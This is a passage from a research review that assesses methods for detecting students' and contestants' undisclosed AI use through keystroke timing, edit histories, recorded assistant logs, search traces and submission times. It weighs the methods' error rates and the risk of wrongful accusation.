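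Even the strongest result could not be applied to a whole essay without a further rule, because Mehta and colleagues do not describe how to combine boosting's classifications of individual windows. On unseen writers, boosting's false-positive rate was 2.3% under the definition in the metrics section and 3.4% under the swapped definition, apparently per window. If errors in different windows were independent, 17% to 24% of honest essays with eight windows would have at least one window flagged. The errors are probably not independent, so the share would be lower.

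### Rewording an AI's answer

Typing data separated paraphrase from composing better in the experiments than the theory had suggested.

The 90 people in Mehta and colleagues' paraphrase dataset were mostly students on a course about language models. They had to explain how such models work, in at least 250 words, and analyze the value of chatbots for homework, in at least 500. They answered unaided in one session. In the next, they consulted a chatbot and had to reword its answer before typing. The software blocked copying and pasting.

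TypeNet did best here, with an F1 of 87%. Both of its error rates were about 17.5%, so the confusion over definitions makes no difference, and its detection rate was 65 points above its false-positive rate. If its scores followed the same normal model as Condrey's correlations, these error rates would correspond to an effect size of about 1.87, and a cut-off strict enough for 1% false positives would catch about a third of the paraphrased work. Boosting did worse, wrongly flagging 26% of genuine writing under the metrics-section definition or 16% under the swapped one. Both rates are far higher than a university could accept.

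These scores may also be too high, because the group may not have put different students in the training and test sets when it tested each dataset on its own. Mehta and colleagues state only that the training and test sequences did not overlap, so the same student could have contributed typing to both. The 2024 study showed how much TypeNet's scores improve when its training data include the typists it is tested on.

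Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, did keep the people separate. Sixty-nine university students in Korea each spent about two hours writing answers of 100 to 120 words under three conditions: unaided, paraphrasing ChatGPT and transcribing ChatGPT. Each condition had six questions, three less demanding (such as naming two historical figures) and three more demanding (such as evaluating the use of English loanwords in Korean).

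The group compared two sets of measures. The temporal measures were how long people held particular keys and how long they took between particular pairs of keys. The rhythmic measures summarized pauses, bursts and deletions, regardless of which keys people pressed. The results below are for the temporal measures and a form of gradient boosting, tested on students who were not in the training data.

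| How the student wrote | Labeled unaided | Labeled paraphrased | Labeled transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 95.2% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrased | 15.2% | 82.9% | 1.9% |
| Transcribed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If a verdict of either kind of assistance counts as a flag, this classifier flagged 85% of the paraphrased work and 5% of the unaided work. The 80-point gap is well above what theory suggested for paraphrase. But each verdict used all six of a student's answers, at least 600 words in total, and each row has only 105 samples, with some students appearing more than once. The 5% is five samples, so it gives only a rough idea of the false-positive rate.

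The way the students paraphrased probably helped the classifier too. The chatbot's answer stayed on the screen in a second box, and Roh and colleagues told the students to swap in synonyms and change the sentence structure. A researcher checked that they had changed enough. Rewording a visible text sentence by sentence is fairly close to copying. A student who reads a paragraph, thinks about it and then explains it from memory would probably type more like a person composing, but none of these experiments tested that.

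The classifiers were also less accurate when the kind of question changed between training and testing. When Roh and colleagues trained on the demanding questions and tested on the easier ones, or the reverse, accuracy with the temporal measures was below 72% in every case, compared with about 93% when they mixed the questions. Accuracy with the rhythmic measures was still 81 to 87%. The group attributes the difference to mental effort. Another possible reason is that the two sets of questions called for different words, and the temporal measures depend on which letters people type.

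Rhythmic measures therefore seem better for a school that sets many kinds of assignment, but they wrongly flagged more genuine writing. With the mixed questions, gradient boosting on rhythmic measures labeled 17% of unaided work as assisted. One classifier trained and tested only on the demanding questions mislabeled 26%. In both cases, most of the errors were unaided answers that the program misclassified as paraphrase, as theory predicts.

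Both groups also tested people who saw only the finished text. In Korea, 18 readers correctly identified 69% of unaided answers, 42% of paraphrased ones and 49% of transcribed ones, where guessing would give 33%. The 44 evaluators in Mehta and colleagues' study did no better than chance. The keystroke models easily outperformed the human readers, and in most of Mehta and colleagues' comparisons they also outperformed DetectGPT, a text detector from 2023, and the open-weight language model Llama 3.3. These are weak baselines, though. Neither group tested Pangram or GPTZero, which rarely miss plain chatbot text, so the experiments do not show that typing data would improve on the best text detectors when a student has simply copied an answer.

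### Which session came first

In the studies by Kundu et al. and Mehta et al., every student wrote unaided first and used AI second. By the second session, the students knew the software and the task. If the questions were the same both times, as the description of the paraphrase experiment suggests, they had also composed their own answers already. A student who answered the same question twice without AI would probably pause less and type faster the second time, so a classifier trained on these sessions might partly be detecting repetition.

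Neither study had a control group that wrote unaided in both sessions, which would have shown how large this effect is. The researchers could also have given half the students the AI session first, with different questions in each session. Roh and colleagues used new questions when 50 of their students came back for a second round, but this paper analyzes only the first round and does not mention varying the order of the three conditions. At Stony Brook, composing had to come first because people retyped their own text.

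Crossley and colleagues avoided the problem of order by using different people for composing and copying, though the groups may have differed. Their study and that of Mehta and colleagues have different weaknesses, but both found that transcription is easy to detect when the classifier has trained on similar material, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The figures for paraphrase are less secure because they all come from designs in which repetition could have helped.

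According to Ferlazzo (2026), in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, Kumar does not think the method is ready to decide misconduct cases by itself, and he wants it tested outside the laboratory.

### Comparing people with themselves

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Chinese Pinyin Keystrokes by Comparing Transcription and Composition Tasks*, analyzed the typing of 34 graduate students who copied a philosophical passage of about 173 characters in five minutes and wrote an argument in up to 30 minutes. This is close to the same-person study that Condrey wanted, but it was in Chinese, and the researchers did not calculate his correlation, use AI text or train a classifier.

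Typing Chinese involves a step that typing English does not. With Pinyin, the usual system, the writer enters the sound of a word in Latin letters and then picks the right characters from a list. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the intervals between letters separately from the time spent choosing characters.

The students took longer between letters when composing, and the intervals varied more. Both test statistics are the largest that 34 pairs can produce, so every student changed in the same direction. The students also took longer to choose characters and deleted more. But long pauses after a finished character, which should reflect planning, were not reliably more frequent in composing than in copying.

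The coefficient of variation also rose, with an effect size of 1.58. This is not comparable to Condrey's 1.82 because Xu and colleagues compared each student's own behavior across tasks, so their figure most likely measures how consistently people change between tasks. It can be large even if a slow, uneven typist copies at the same rhythm as a fast typist composes, in which case an examiner with a single log could not tell copying from composing.

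These results support Condrey's advice to compare a student with a personal baseline, but only if that baseline is stable. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* (2026) followed middle-school students' writing over time and found that most keystroke measures varied widely between tasks for the same student. A few measures of word-production timing were moderately stable, but measures of revision, which separated composers from copyists well in Crossley and colleagues' experiment, were not. Adults may be more consistent, but a supervised sample from one assignment could still be a poor baseline for the next.

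Logs of genuine work also differ with the kind of work. In the ETS report *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018) compared logs of these three activities. They report that people who were drafting paused at the boundaries of words and sentences and sometimes jumped back within the sentence they had just written. People who were editing paused for a very long time before jumping elsewhere in the text, and typed very little. In the experiments with AI text, students wrote short answers from scratch in one sitting, so a classifier trained on those experiments has no examples of a student spending an hour improving a half-finished essay.

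### Differences between groups of writers

ETS has also studied detection in writing tests, where the stakes for writers are higher than in a paid experiment. Hao cites two studies he co-wrote, one led by Deane and published in 2025, and one led by Yang Jiang that evaluated whether the predictive models were fair. He reports that keystroke measures effectively distinguished authentic writing from copied or AI-generated responses. His chapter gives no error rates for either study and no results by demographic group, so it supports the claim that the method works on test essays but doesn't show whether errors affect some groups more than others.

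Hao describes other work by Jiang and colleagues, on a large set of test essays, in which carefully built text detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native English speakers. That finding about wording does not carry over to typing. A detector trained on fluent typists could treat slow, hesitant typing in a second language as unusual even if the essay's wording raised no suspicion.

Crossley, Mehta, Roh and their colleagues do not break down detection errors by group either, although Roh and colleagues recorded each student's age, gender and handedness. The participants in these experiments were mostly university students or experienced online workers, who presumably type a lot.

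Weaker writers might be more likely to be mistaken for copyists, judging by one result in the Chinese study. Among the 34 students, those who paused more often while spelling out a character tended to write worse arguments, with a correlation of −0.48. Pausing in the middle of words was also one of the marks of copying in Crossley and colleagues' experiment. The connection is speculative, because typing works differently in the two languages and Xu and colleagues did not find more of these pauses in copying than in composing. Crossley and colleagues could not have noticed such a problem, because every genuine essay they used had earned a high mark.

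## AI help in recorded work sessions

In most of the typing experiments, researchers told people to type existing text by hand. People who use AI without such instructions often accept a suggestion inside the editor or paste from a chat window. The text then appears all at once, so an edit history can be enough to reveal it.

### From saved versions to measurements

A diff compares two versions of a file and lists the text added and removed. Running a diff on each pair of consecutive snapshots turns an edit history into a series of insertions and deletions. The table shows an invented log of a student working on a short program.

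| Snapshot | Time | Length (characters) | Added since last | Deleted since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | 400 | – | – |
| 2 | 0:30 | 460 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 1:00 | 1,060 | 600 | 0 |
| 4 | 1:30 | 970 | 60 | 150 |
| 5 | 2:00 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |

The student added 800 characters in all, 600 of them (75%) in one interval, the largest insertion. The student also deleted 200 characters, a deletion ratio of 25%. If 180 of the deleted characters came from the 600-character block, 420 of the block's characters remain at the end, a survival rate of 70%.

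Typing 600 characters in 30 seconds is about 240 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, so the student almost certainly brought the block in from somewhere else.

That inference depends on how often the software saves. If it had kept only the first and last snapshots, the diff would show 620 characters added and 20 deleted in two minutes. That is about 62 words a minute, which many people can type, and the record would contain no sign of the block or of the student's changes to it. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (Zafar, Minhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that saves an essay every three minutes and also logs keystrokes. A pasted paragraph would not stand out in the saved versions alone, because a person typing at an ordinary pace could add 1,250 characters between saves.

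Programming software often records more than the text. The logs described in *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) include program runs, error messages, debugging, pauses, and copying and pasting.

### Three datasets and a simulation

Davalos and Zhang applied measures like these to writing and programming, using three public datasets rather than collecting new data from people.

The writing data come from CoAuthor, a set of 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid online workers wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The log labels every insertion as the writer's or the model's, so an analyst can track each character and its source to the end of the session. Davalos and Zhang put the 194 sessions with fewer than three AI insertions in a "minimal-AI" group and the other 1,253 in a collaborative group. Only 56 sessions had no AI text.

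The programming data came from *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which 243 programmers worked with seven language models of varying quality, through either autocomplete or a chat window. The programmers accepted only 589 of 5,204 autocomplete suggestions. Of the recordings, 219 were long enough to analyze; 88 of these had no AI help and 131 had at least two instances of it.

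The third dataset, known as CS1 after the usual name for a first programming course, supplies the pre-chatbot programming records from 2019. It contains 5.1 million keystrokes by 487 students. These records may no longer reflect how students work honestly. *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features* (2026), which uses other programming logs from 2019, warns that AI assistants may have changed how students edit.

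None of the datasets contains wholesale delegation to AI, so Davalos and Zhang simulated it. They generated 400 writing sessions in which a writer pastes one to three blocks that make up 90 to 98% of the document, pauses to read, and then edits 3 to 12% of the characters at a pace taken from a real writer. They also generated 150 programming traces with one or two large insertions near the start, followed by small edits copied from the traces of people who had no AI help.

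In the real sessions, AI text mostly arrived in larger pieces than people's own work. Among 45 programmers whose recordings allowed a comparison, intervals with AI help added 188 characters on average and other intervals added 51. The difference was less clear in writing, where the typical AI insertion was longer than 95% of the writer's own bursts in only 19% of sessions. The difference also shrank when a longer pause was used to mark the end of a burst, because a longer cut-off joins more of the writer's typing into each burst. Davalos and Zhang found that it fell from 3.73 standard deviations of the within-session gap with a half-second cut-off to 1.13 with two seconds and 0.52 with three.

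### What people keep

Writers kept about 93% of the characters they accepted from GPT-3 in their final documents. They deleted 7.2% of the AI's text and 9.6% of their own. Programmers kept only 14% of accepted autocomplete suggestions intact and discarded 62%. They discarded 81% of the code they copied from the chat window and kept none of it intact.

The 93% is a share of characters, while the 14% is a share of whole suggestions. In the five-snapshot example, 70% of the block's characters survived, but the block would not count as intact.

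The test for code is also strict. Davalos and Zhang took every 20-character run in each suggestion and checked how many appeared in the final program. A 100-character suggestion has 81 such runs, and changing one character in the middle breaks 20 of them. A programmer could rename one variable, keep the rest of the suggestion, and still have it fall outside the 14%. The 62% that programmers discarded is better evidence that they treated AI text differently from how the writers did.

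Other programmers seem to keep more of what AI suggests. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers doing their own work. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. Most completions ended up either nearly whole or gone. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Davalos and Zhang cite the 31% as agreeing with their result, but their figure for discarded suggestions is twice as high. Some of the models in the RealHumanEval experiment were weak, which may explain part of the gap.

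Davalos and Zhang suggest that programmers revise more because code has to run, while nothing forces a writer to check a sentence. They also caution that the two groups differed in who they were, what they were making, how long the suggestions were and how the software recorded them. The writers were choosing short suggestions and paused for a median of 2.8 seconds after accepting one, so keeping the text may reflect a reasonable choice more than a lack of thought.

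A high survival rate is ambiguous even when the examiner knows the source of the text. The person may have accepted everything without reading it, or may have rejected the bad suggestions before they entered the document.

### Sorting the sessions

Davalos and Zhang then tested whether a random forest could tell the kinds of session apart without the labels that mark AI text. For writing, they gave it eight measures, such as the largest burst, the share of text deleted and the frequency of pauses. For programming, they gave it seven, because snapshots don't contain typing intervals.

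| Kind of session | Writing sessions | F1 | Programming traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AI (writing) or none (programming) | 194 | 0.61 | 88 | 0.59 |
| Collaboration | 1,253 | 0.94 | 131 | 0.70 |
| Simulated delegation | 400 | 0.998 | 150 | 0.997 |

The classifier detected simulated delegation almost perfectly. It misclassified one of the 1,447 real writing sessions (0.07%) and one of the 219 real programming traces (0.46%) as delegation. Because each rate is based on a single error, the true error rates could plausibly be as high as about 0.4% and 2.5%.

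The classifier was much worse at separating collaboration from work with little or no AI. Its F1 of 0.94 for collaborative writing is high mainly because most of the real writing sessions were collaborative. The overall accuracy of 91.8% implies that it labeled about 90% of the real writing sessions correctly, but labeling all of them collaborative would have been right 87% of the time. In programming, the corresponding figures are about 65% and 60%.

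In writing, a rule that flagged large bursts would have tended to pick out the sessions with little AI help. The median session with little AI had a largest burst of 242 characters, compared with 167 in collaborative sessions, perhaps because stopping to consider suggestions broke up the typing. In programming, the largest insertion was bigger with AI help, at 354 characters compared with 167.

Davalos and Zhang consider the confusion between these groups desirable because students who use AI as permitted should not be flagged. That is reasonable where the rules allow such use, but where they forbid all AI help, the confusion causes the method to miss most violations.

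A simple detector for delegation flags any writing session whose largest burst exceeds 511 characters. It caught 97% of simulated delegation and flagged 1.7% of real sessions, about 25 of them. The random forest does better because it also uses pauses and how unevenly the text arrives.

A person could trigger the rule without pasting anything, by typing at an ordinary pace for about 74 seconds with no two-second pause. Someone who had planned a paragraph thoroughly could do this.

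### How much follows from the simulation

Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that the near-perfect separation is "partly by construction." They defined delegation as pasting at least 90% of a document in a few blocks, and gave the classifier measures of how concentrated the text was. In the CoAuthor sessions, GPT-3 could offer at most 30 tokens at a time, a little over 20 words, so no writer could accept an AI insertion close to the simulated size. The classifier never had to classify a writer between these extremes, such as a student who pastes three paragraphs of a ten-paragraph essay and writes the rest.

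Every example of delegation came from the simulator and every other example came from a real person, so the classifier could have succeeded by detecting anything unrealistic in the simulated sessions. When Davalos and Zhang removed the most useful measure, F1 fell only to 0.996 in writing and 0.977 in programming. When they made the simulated reading pauses more realistic, F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.998. The result therefore does not depend on one measure, but other differences between simulated and real people could still explain it.

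At least one real student has behaved much like the simulator. In *PasteTrace*, McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (2025) tested a program editor that logs every edit. They told students in two introductory courses that they were free to copy, and planted solutions online. One student's log consisted of a 75-line paste from ChatGPT followed by about 38 small changes. The study received only 24 submissions, two of them empty, which is too few to show how common this pattern is.

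Other logs from the same trial were harder to interpret. One student copied code from a video of someone else coding, and the log contained only steady typing from top to bottom, with no large paste. Another pasted a large section from an earlier project and then spent about eight hours improving it. McDonald and colleagues judged the second student's work legitimate, although a test based on the largest insertion might well flag it. They could not reach a conclusion about a third student's code.

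### From paid tasks to coursework

The CoAuthor writers had no grade at stake and no reason to hide their use of the AI, which the software openly offered. The RealHumanEval programmers also did short tasks under laboratory conditions. A student with an assignment due in two weeks, however, may start it in one program, continue in another and use a chatbot on a phone. In one course with a two-week project, 41 students worked in 406 sessions, about ten each. Text written elsewhere is likely to appear at the start of a session, as one large insertion.

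Real coursework can also contain a lot of pasting. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) compares logs from two years of an introductory programming course at Utah State University. In fall 2024, when the course banned AI, pastes made up 61.0% of the characters entered. In fall 2025, when students could use AI freely but had to explain their code in an interview after each assignment, the share rose to 68.1%. The number of pastes per submission barely changed, so students seem to have pasted larger blocks.

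Fowles and colleagues count any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, including the editor's autocompletions, so the 61.0% is a poor estimate of forbidden AI use in 2024. It does suggest that the 2019 logs, in which a single insertion above 100 characters was extremely rare, may be a bad guide to current classes. A cut-off based on those logs could flag many students, with no way to tell from the logs how many of them were flagged correctly.

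The policy change was also hard to see in measures of effort. Fowles and colleagues expected students who could use AI to spend less time and press fewer keys, but found no evidence of either. They think the interviews led students to work to understand the code. The two classes had different students in different years, and chatbots improved in between, so the seven-point rise in pasting may not be entirely due to the new policy.

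Heavy typing does not show that someone worked without AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) tracked developers over a long period and found that the number of characters typed grew by 587 among AI users and 75 among non-users. Deletions grew by 102 among AI users and about 8 among non-users. People who adopt AI may be doing more work in the editor.

Students who know that software is recording them may also avoid pasting. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes a programming course that required students to use Provena, a recorder that Price designed. For one project, the paper summarizes an earlier analysis of submissions that instructors had labeled highly suspicious. Most of those students had typed their code instead of pasting it, but they had spent little active time on it and had written it in order with few changes. If the instructors looked at the recordings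 before labeling the submissions, they may have applied the label partly because of the linear typing, in which case the typing is not independent evidence of cheating. Nobody had yet evaluated Provena's accuracy when the course used it, and the instructors did not use it to accuse anyone.

The typing in these cases is closer to that in the transcription experiments than to that in the simulated delegation. Davalos and Zhang concede that their method would not detect a student who retypes AI text at a natural pace.

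### When the recorder can see the AI

Some systems record the AI tool as well as the document, which removes some of the guesswork. *RECAP* (He, Ma et al., 2026) describes an extension for a widely used code editor that keeps a hidden copy of a student's files. The extension records a version whenever the student saves a file, and captures unsaved changes after a five-second pause or every 30 seconds during continuous work. It also stores conversations with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, including the exact code Copilot proposed.

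To decide where an edit came from, the software checks the changes made in the five minutes after a Copilot proposal for lines that resemble it, allowing for small differences such as formatting. If nothing matches, it marks the edit as probably from an outside source when the new text exceeds a set size or would have required typing faster than 100 words a minute. It would mark the block in the five-snapshot example, which works out to 240 words a minute. It could also mark a function that a student moved from one file to another.

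He and colleagues used the system in the course with the two-week project. They recorded 8,239 versions of the students' code and 2,034 messages to Copilot, but 12 of the 41 students left no conversations. They attribute this to students using AI tools elsewhere, such as ChatGPT in a browser. For those students, the software could only guess from speed and size, as Davalos and Zhang's method does.

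Recorded AI use also varies far more continuously than Davalos and Zhang's three groups suggest. For *Editrail*, Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people on two 20-minute programming tasks. They told half to use AI freely and the other half to use it only when stuck. AI's share of a person's edits ranged from 4% to 99% and averaged 23%.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 12 people, mostly teaching assistants and tutors, to answer questions about how particular students had used AI. They scored an average of 0.79 out of 1 with a timeline that colored AI contributions, and 0.31 with only the final code and the chat history. Several still felt that they understood the students' AI use well from the chat history, so anyone who judges a student from a transcript may be overconfident. The timeline relied on a direct record of Copilot's contributions, so the 0.79 does not show that people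 can infer AI use from edits alone.

Even with a complete record, people can disagree about how much a student relied on the AI. For *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave web-programming students a chatbot and collected 79 conversations and 2,708 records of code edits. They divided the work into 427 segments and rated how engaged the student was in asking for help and in using the answer. In 44% of segments the student was passive in both, for example by pasting the assignment's instructions into the chatbot and then pasting its answer into the program. Their definition of passive use also covers typing out the chatbot's code by hand, which an edit history would not show as a paste.

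The human raters agreed on 84% of segments when judging how students asked for help, but only 72% when judging how they used the answers. The best language models achieved an F1 of 0.81 for spotting passive requests and 0.76 for passive use. The raters and the models had access to the conversations, but an examiner working from an ordinary edit history would not. Jin and colleagues also excluded 11 conversations because the students had copied code from outside, presumably from another chatbot, even though the researchers had given them one and told them they were being logged.

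### Searching with an AI helper

Some work produces a series of decisions instead of a text. *Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks* (King, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a series can reveal AI help, using data from an earlier experiment with 398 online workers. Each worker turned two dials with 24 settings each to find the combination with the highest value. The 576 combinations formed a hidden landscape with either one peak or four. Every worker searched four landscapes, two alone and two with an AI helper, and saw the value of each combination after trying it.

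The AI helper used a form of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a minor peak, and does so less often as the search goes on. King and colleagues expected people and the AI to differ in how they balanced exploring new areas with refining a good position. They counted a move as exploration if it landed at least three total steps across both dials from every earlier position, and otherwise as exploitation.

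King and colleagues turned each search into a 24-by-24 image of the combinations tried and their values, with extra layers marking exploration and exploitation. A small image-recognition network classified the image, while a second network processed the sequence of exploring and exploiting moves. Together, the networks detected AI help with 86.6% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. King and colleagues say that even trained human observers could not tell searches done with AI help from those done without it.

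The order of the moves contributed little. Accuracy was 85.8% without it. Before King and colleagues tuned the networks, accuracy was 82.3% with the plain picture and 82.7% with all the exploration layers. Most of the evidence therefore seems to lie in which combinations a person tried rather than when they tried them. A student can remove the most obvious trace of AI help with an essay by retyping the text, but someone who follows an AI's suggested moves still leaves those moves in the record.

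An accuracy of 86.6% on a balanced set means that the false-positive and miss rates average about 13%, far too high for accusing individuals. The figure may also be somewhat inflated, because King and colleagues tuned the networks on the same dataset that they later split for testing, and they do not mention keeping each worker's four searches on the same side of the split. Their method needed hundreds of labeled searches made with one particular helper, and they did not test it on another, although they argue that it requires no knowledge of how the helper works.

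## Submission and solving times on live platforms

Most contest, homework and survey platforms record far less than the systems described above, often little more than submission times. An examiner might use these times to spot an answer that came sooner than anyone could have read the question, a run of answers to hard questions in the last few minutes, or answers submitted at almost even intervals. Reading and typing speeds firmly limit how early an honest answer can arrive. Late runs and even spacing are suspicious only if honest people rarely produce them.

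### Answers that come too soon

Suppose a programming puzzle is 300 words long and its solution takes 400 characters of code. Reading the puzzle at 250 words a minute takes 72 seconds, and typing the solution at 144 milliseconds a key takes another 58, for a total of a little over two minutes without any time to think. Experts skim and type faster, so a platform should base its limit on the fastest people rather than typical ones.

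Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, used to publish data that could help set such a limit. Each puzzle unlocks for everyone at the same moment, and the site listed the first hundred people to solve it. In the Advent of Code (2022) list for December 2, the fastest solver took 2 minutes 38 seconds for both parts of the puzzle and the 18th took 4 minutes 33 seconds. ChatGPT had been out for two days, so most of these people were probably working unaided. A participant in *Advent of Code 2024*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, noted that the winner on December 1 of that year had finished the first part in 4 seconds and both parts in 9. A reply relayed a claim that the winner had posted the AI-generated solution. A forum thread is a weak source for that claim, but 4 seconds is too short to read any puzzle and type an answer.

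This inference is strong only because nobody could see the puzzle before it unlocked. In a course, a student might have solved the problem on paper and opened the page just to enter the answer, or gotten the question earlier from a friend. The limit is also easy to get around, since someone with an AI's answer can wait three minutes before submitting it.

An older version of the Advent of Code FAQ by Eric Wastl, who makes the puzzles, asked people not to use AI to solve them automatically until that day's global leaderboard was full, which took between two minutes and an hour. Wastl removed the global leaderboard after ten years, and the Advent of Code (2026) event doesn't have one either. He explains that the leaderboard was one of the largest sources of stress for him, the site's infrastructure and many users, and that some people attacked the site by flooding it with traffic. In a separate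 answer he advises against using AI on the puzzles, but he doesn't give AI use as a reason for the removal, so his decision isn't evidence that AI users had overrun the leaderboard.

### Removals from Codeforces contests

The largest study of timing on a live platform, by Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *FAIR*, covers Codeforces, the most widely used site for programming contests. A typical round lasts about two hours and has about five problems. Contestants submit code, a server tests it immediately, and their ratings change after each round. Divisions run from 1, for the strongest contestants, to 4, for the weakest.

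Pan and colleagues downloaded the records of all 336 rated contests held between 2022 and 2025, which contain 4.8 million participations and 64 million submissions. They also interviewed 37 contestants, problem setters, coaches and platform stewards, and surveyed 207 contestants. In the survey, 89% agreed that using AI during an official contest is essentially cheating, but only about 61% trusted organizers to enforce the rules fairly.

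Codeforces removed entrants from the standings after invalidating at least one of their submissions. It removed 0.18% of entrants in Division 1, about 1.8% in Division 2, and 2 to 3% in Divisions 3 and 4. On September 14, 2024, Codeforces announced explicit rules on AI. Removals did not jump afterwards, and the rates in Divisions 2 and 3 fell slightly.

A steady removal rate is hard to interpret because the new rules may have deterred people, or AI-written code may have escaped the checks. The count also includes people who copied from other contestants. The interviews give some reason to suspect that many AI users went uncaught. One interviewee, who coordinates contests for beginners, had seen people rely on AI in thirty contests without an automated flag. Several stewards described detection software that mainly covers beginner contests, with plagiarism checks and manual review for the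 higher levels. If Codeforces works the same way, part of the gap between 0.18% and 3% may come from differences in how closely submissions were checked. Pan and colleagues could not interview its stewards, so this is a guess.

Most of the evidence that stewards described came from the code itself, such as its similarity to other submissions, but a few accounts involved timing. A university coach described students who struggled for an hour and then solved three or four hard problems in the final minutes of practice, and considered this almost certain proof of hidden help. The coach may well be right, but some people work on several problems at once and submit them all once they are ready, and submission times would not distinguish them from people who had just received the answers.

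Timing evidence is more convincing when it links many accounts. Volunteer moderators planted deliberately fragile solutions in Telegram groups where contestants trade answers. When an obscure test case broke the code, hundreds of submissions failed together, which is very unlikely among people working independently. Pan and colleagues report that AI had reworded the planted solutions to get them past plagiarism checks. Even so, the failures identify people who used a shared source, some of whom may never have used a chatbot.

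### Evenly spaced answers

Pan and colleagues also looked for contestants whose pace was suspiciously regular. They again used the coefficient of variation, this time for the gaps between a contestant's accepted submissions rather than between key presses. Among contestants with at least three accepted submissions in a contest, they called pacing highly uniform if the coefficient was below 0.2 and extremely uniform if it was below 0.05. They did not count failed attempts or the time from the start of the contest to the first accepted submission.

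After the September 2024 rules, the number of contestants below 0.2 grew sharply in Division 2, Division 4 and the separate Educational rounds. Tens of thousands of cases fell below 0.05, mostly in the middle divisions. The share of accepted submissions written in Python also rose markedly. Pan and colleagues say these patterns are consistent with a spread of scripted or tool-assisted work, but are not direct proof against any individual.

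Three accepted submissions leave only two gaps, which may be similar by chance. Suppose a contestant's answers are accepted 10, 31 and 55 minutes into the contest. The gaps are 21 and 24 minutes, with a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.07. Pan and colleagues would count this contestant as highly uniform, although the times are not unusual.

It is possible to calculate how often this happens by luck. Assume that the gaps are random and memoryless, which means that a contestant's chance of finishing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have already been trying. Let s be the first gap's share of the two gaps combined. For two memoryless gaps with the same average, s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and

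coefficient of variation = |2s − 1|.

The coefficient is below 0.2 when s lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20% of the time, and below 0.05 when s lies between 0.475 and 0.525, which happens 5% of the time. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of gaps. Dividing by one less than that number, which is also common, makes the coefficient about 1.41 times as large here and reduces the chances to 14% and 3.5%. Pan and colleagues do not specify which version they used, so the table gives both results as a range.

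| Accepted submissions | Gaps | Below 0.2 by chance | Below 0.05 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14–20% | 3.5–5% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.2–4.8% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8–1.3% | 0.01–0.02% |

Real gaps are not memoryless, but the measure still fails under more realistic assumptions. If harder problems make the second gap twice as long as the first on average, 13 to 18% of honest contestants with three answers would still fall below 0.2. If each gap consists of two memoryless stages of equal average length, such as finding the method and then writing the code, the gaps vary less and the figure rises to 21 to 30%.

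The tens of thousands of extreme cases are therefore less striking than they sound. Chance alone would produce 10,000 of them if 200,000 to 283,000 participations, or 4 to 6% of the dataset, ended with exactly three accepted submissions. That many could easily do so in contests with about five problems.

Chance alone does not explain why the number grew. But Pan and colleagues report a count of contestants with regular gaps, which will rise if more people enter or if more of them reach three accepted submissions. AI could help more contestants reach three, so the growth might be partly due to AI even if AI users do not space their answers evenly. To check, someone would have to compare the share of regular cases before and after the rules among contestants with the same number of accepted submissions. Requiring five accepted submissions would also help, because few honest contestants would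 then fall below 0.2 by luck.

It is also unclear why AI users would submit at regular intervals. A script on a timer would, but one contestant said that some peers begin by pasting every problem into a chatbot at once. These contestants might receive several answers within minutes and submit them in a burst, or spread them out however they liked. Pan and colleagues did not test the measure on contestants known to have used AI.

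Changes in the code between successive submissions may reveal more than the time between them. In *Empirical Study of Coding Behavior Under Time Constraints*, Azizova, Muradov and Hasanov (2026) analyzed 8,113 submissions by the 343 contestants at the 2020 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. They measured how much of the code changed from each attempt to the next, to separate small refinements from complete rewrites. Contestants averaged about 24 submissions over six problems, or four per problem. These are useful records of unaided work from before chatbots, but the researchers did not test whether AI help changes the pattern. Honest contestants also have a reason to submit less often on Codeforces, which penalizes wrong attempts, than at the Olympiad, which does not penalize them and gives partial credit.

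### The reported risk of a wrong sanction

Pan and colleagues say platforms almost never punish innocent contestants, and estimate the risk to a normal participant at well below 0.01%. They base this on internal reports on ten contests from another platform, whose steward they had interviewed. The platform labeled fewer than 2% of entrants as cheaters, few of those contestants appealed, and it reversed only a handful of several thousand sanctions.

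That figure is a share of all participants, but an accused person needs to know what share of sanctions are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers compatible with that figure, that the ten contests had 150,000 participants, and that the platform sanctioned 3,000 of them and reversed 5 of those sanctions. The reversals would be 0.003% of participants but 0.17% of sanctions.

The count of reversals also leaves out innocent people who did not appeal or whose appeals failed. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 were innocent, one in ten of those appealed, and a third of the appeals succeeded. The platform would still have reversed 5 sanctions, but an entrant's risk of a wrongful sanction would be 0.1%, about thirty times the measured figure, and 5% of the sanctions would be wrong. Nobody knows the real numbers. The same steward said that appeals rarely succeed, which could mean that the sanctions are accurate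 or that contestants struggle to prove their innocence.

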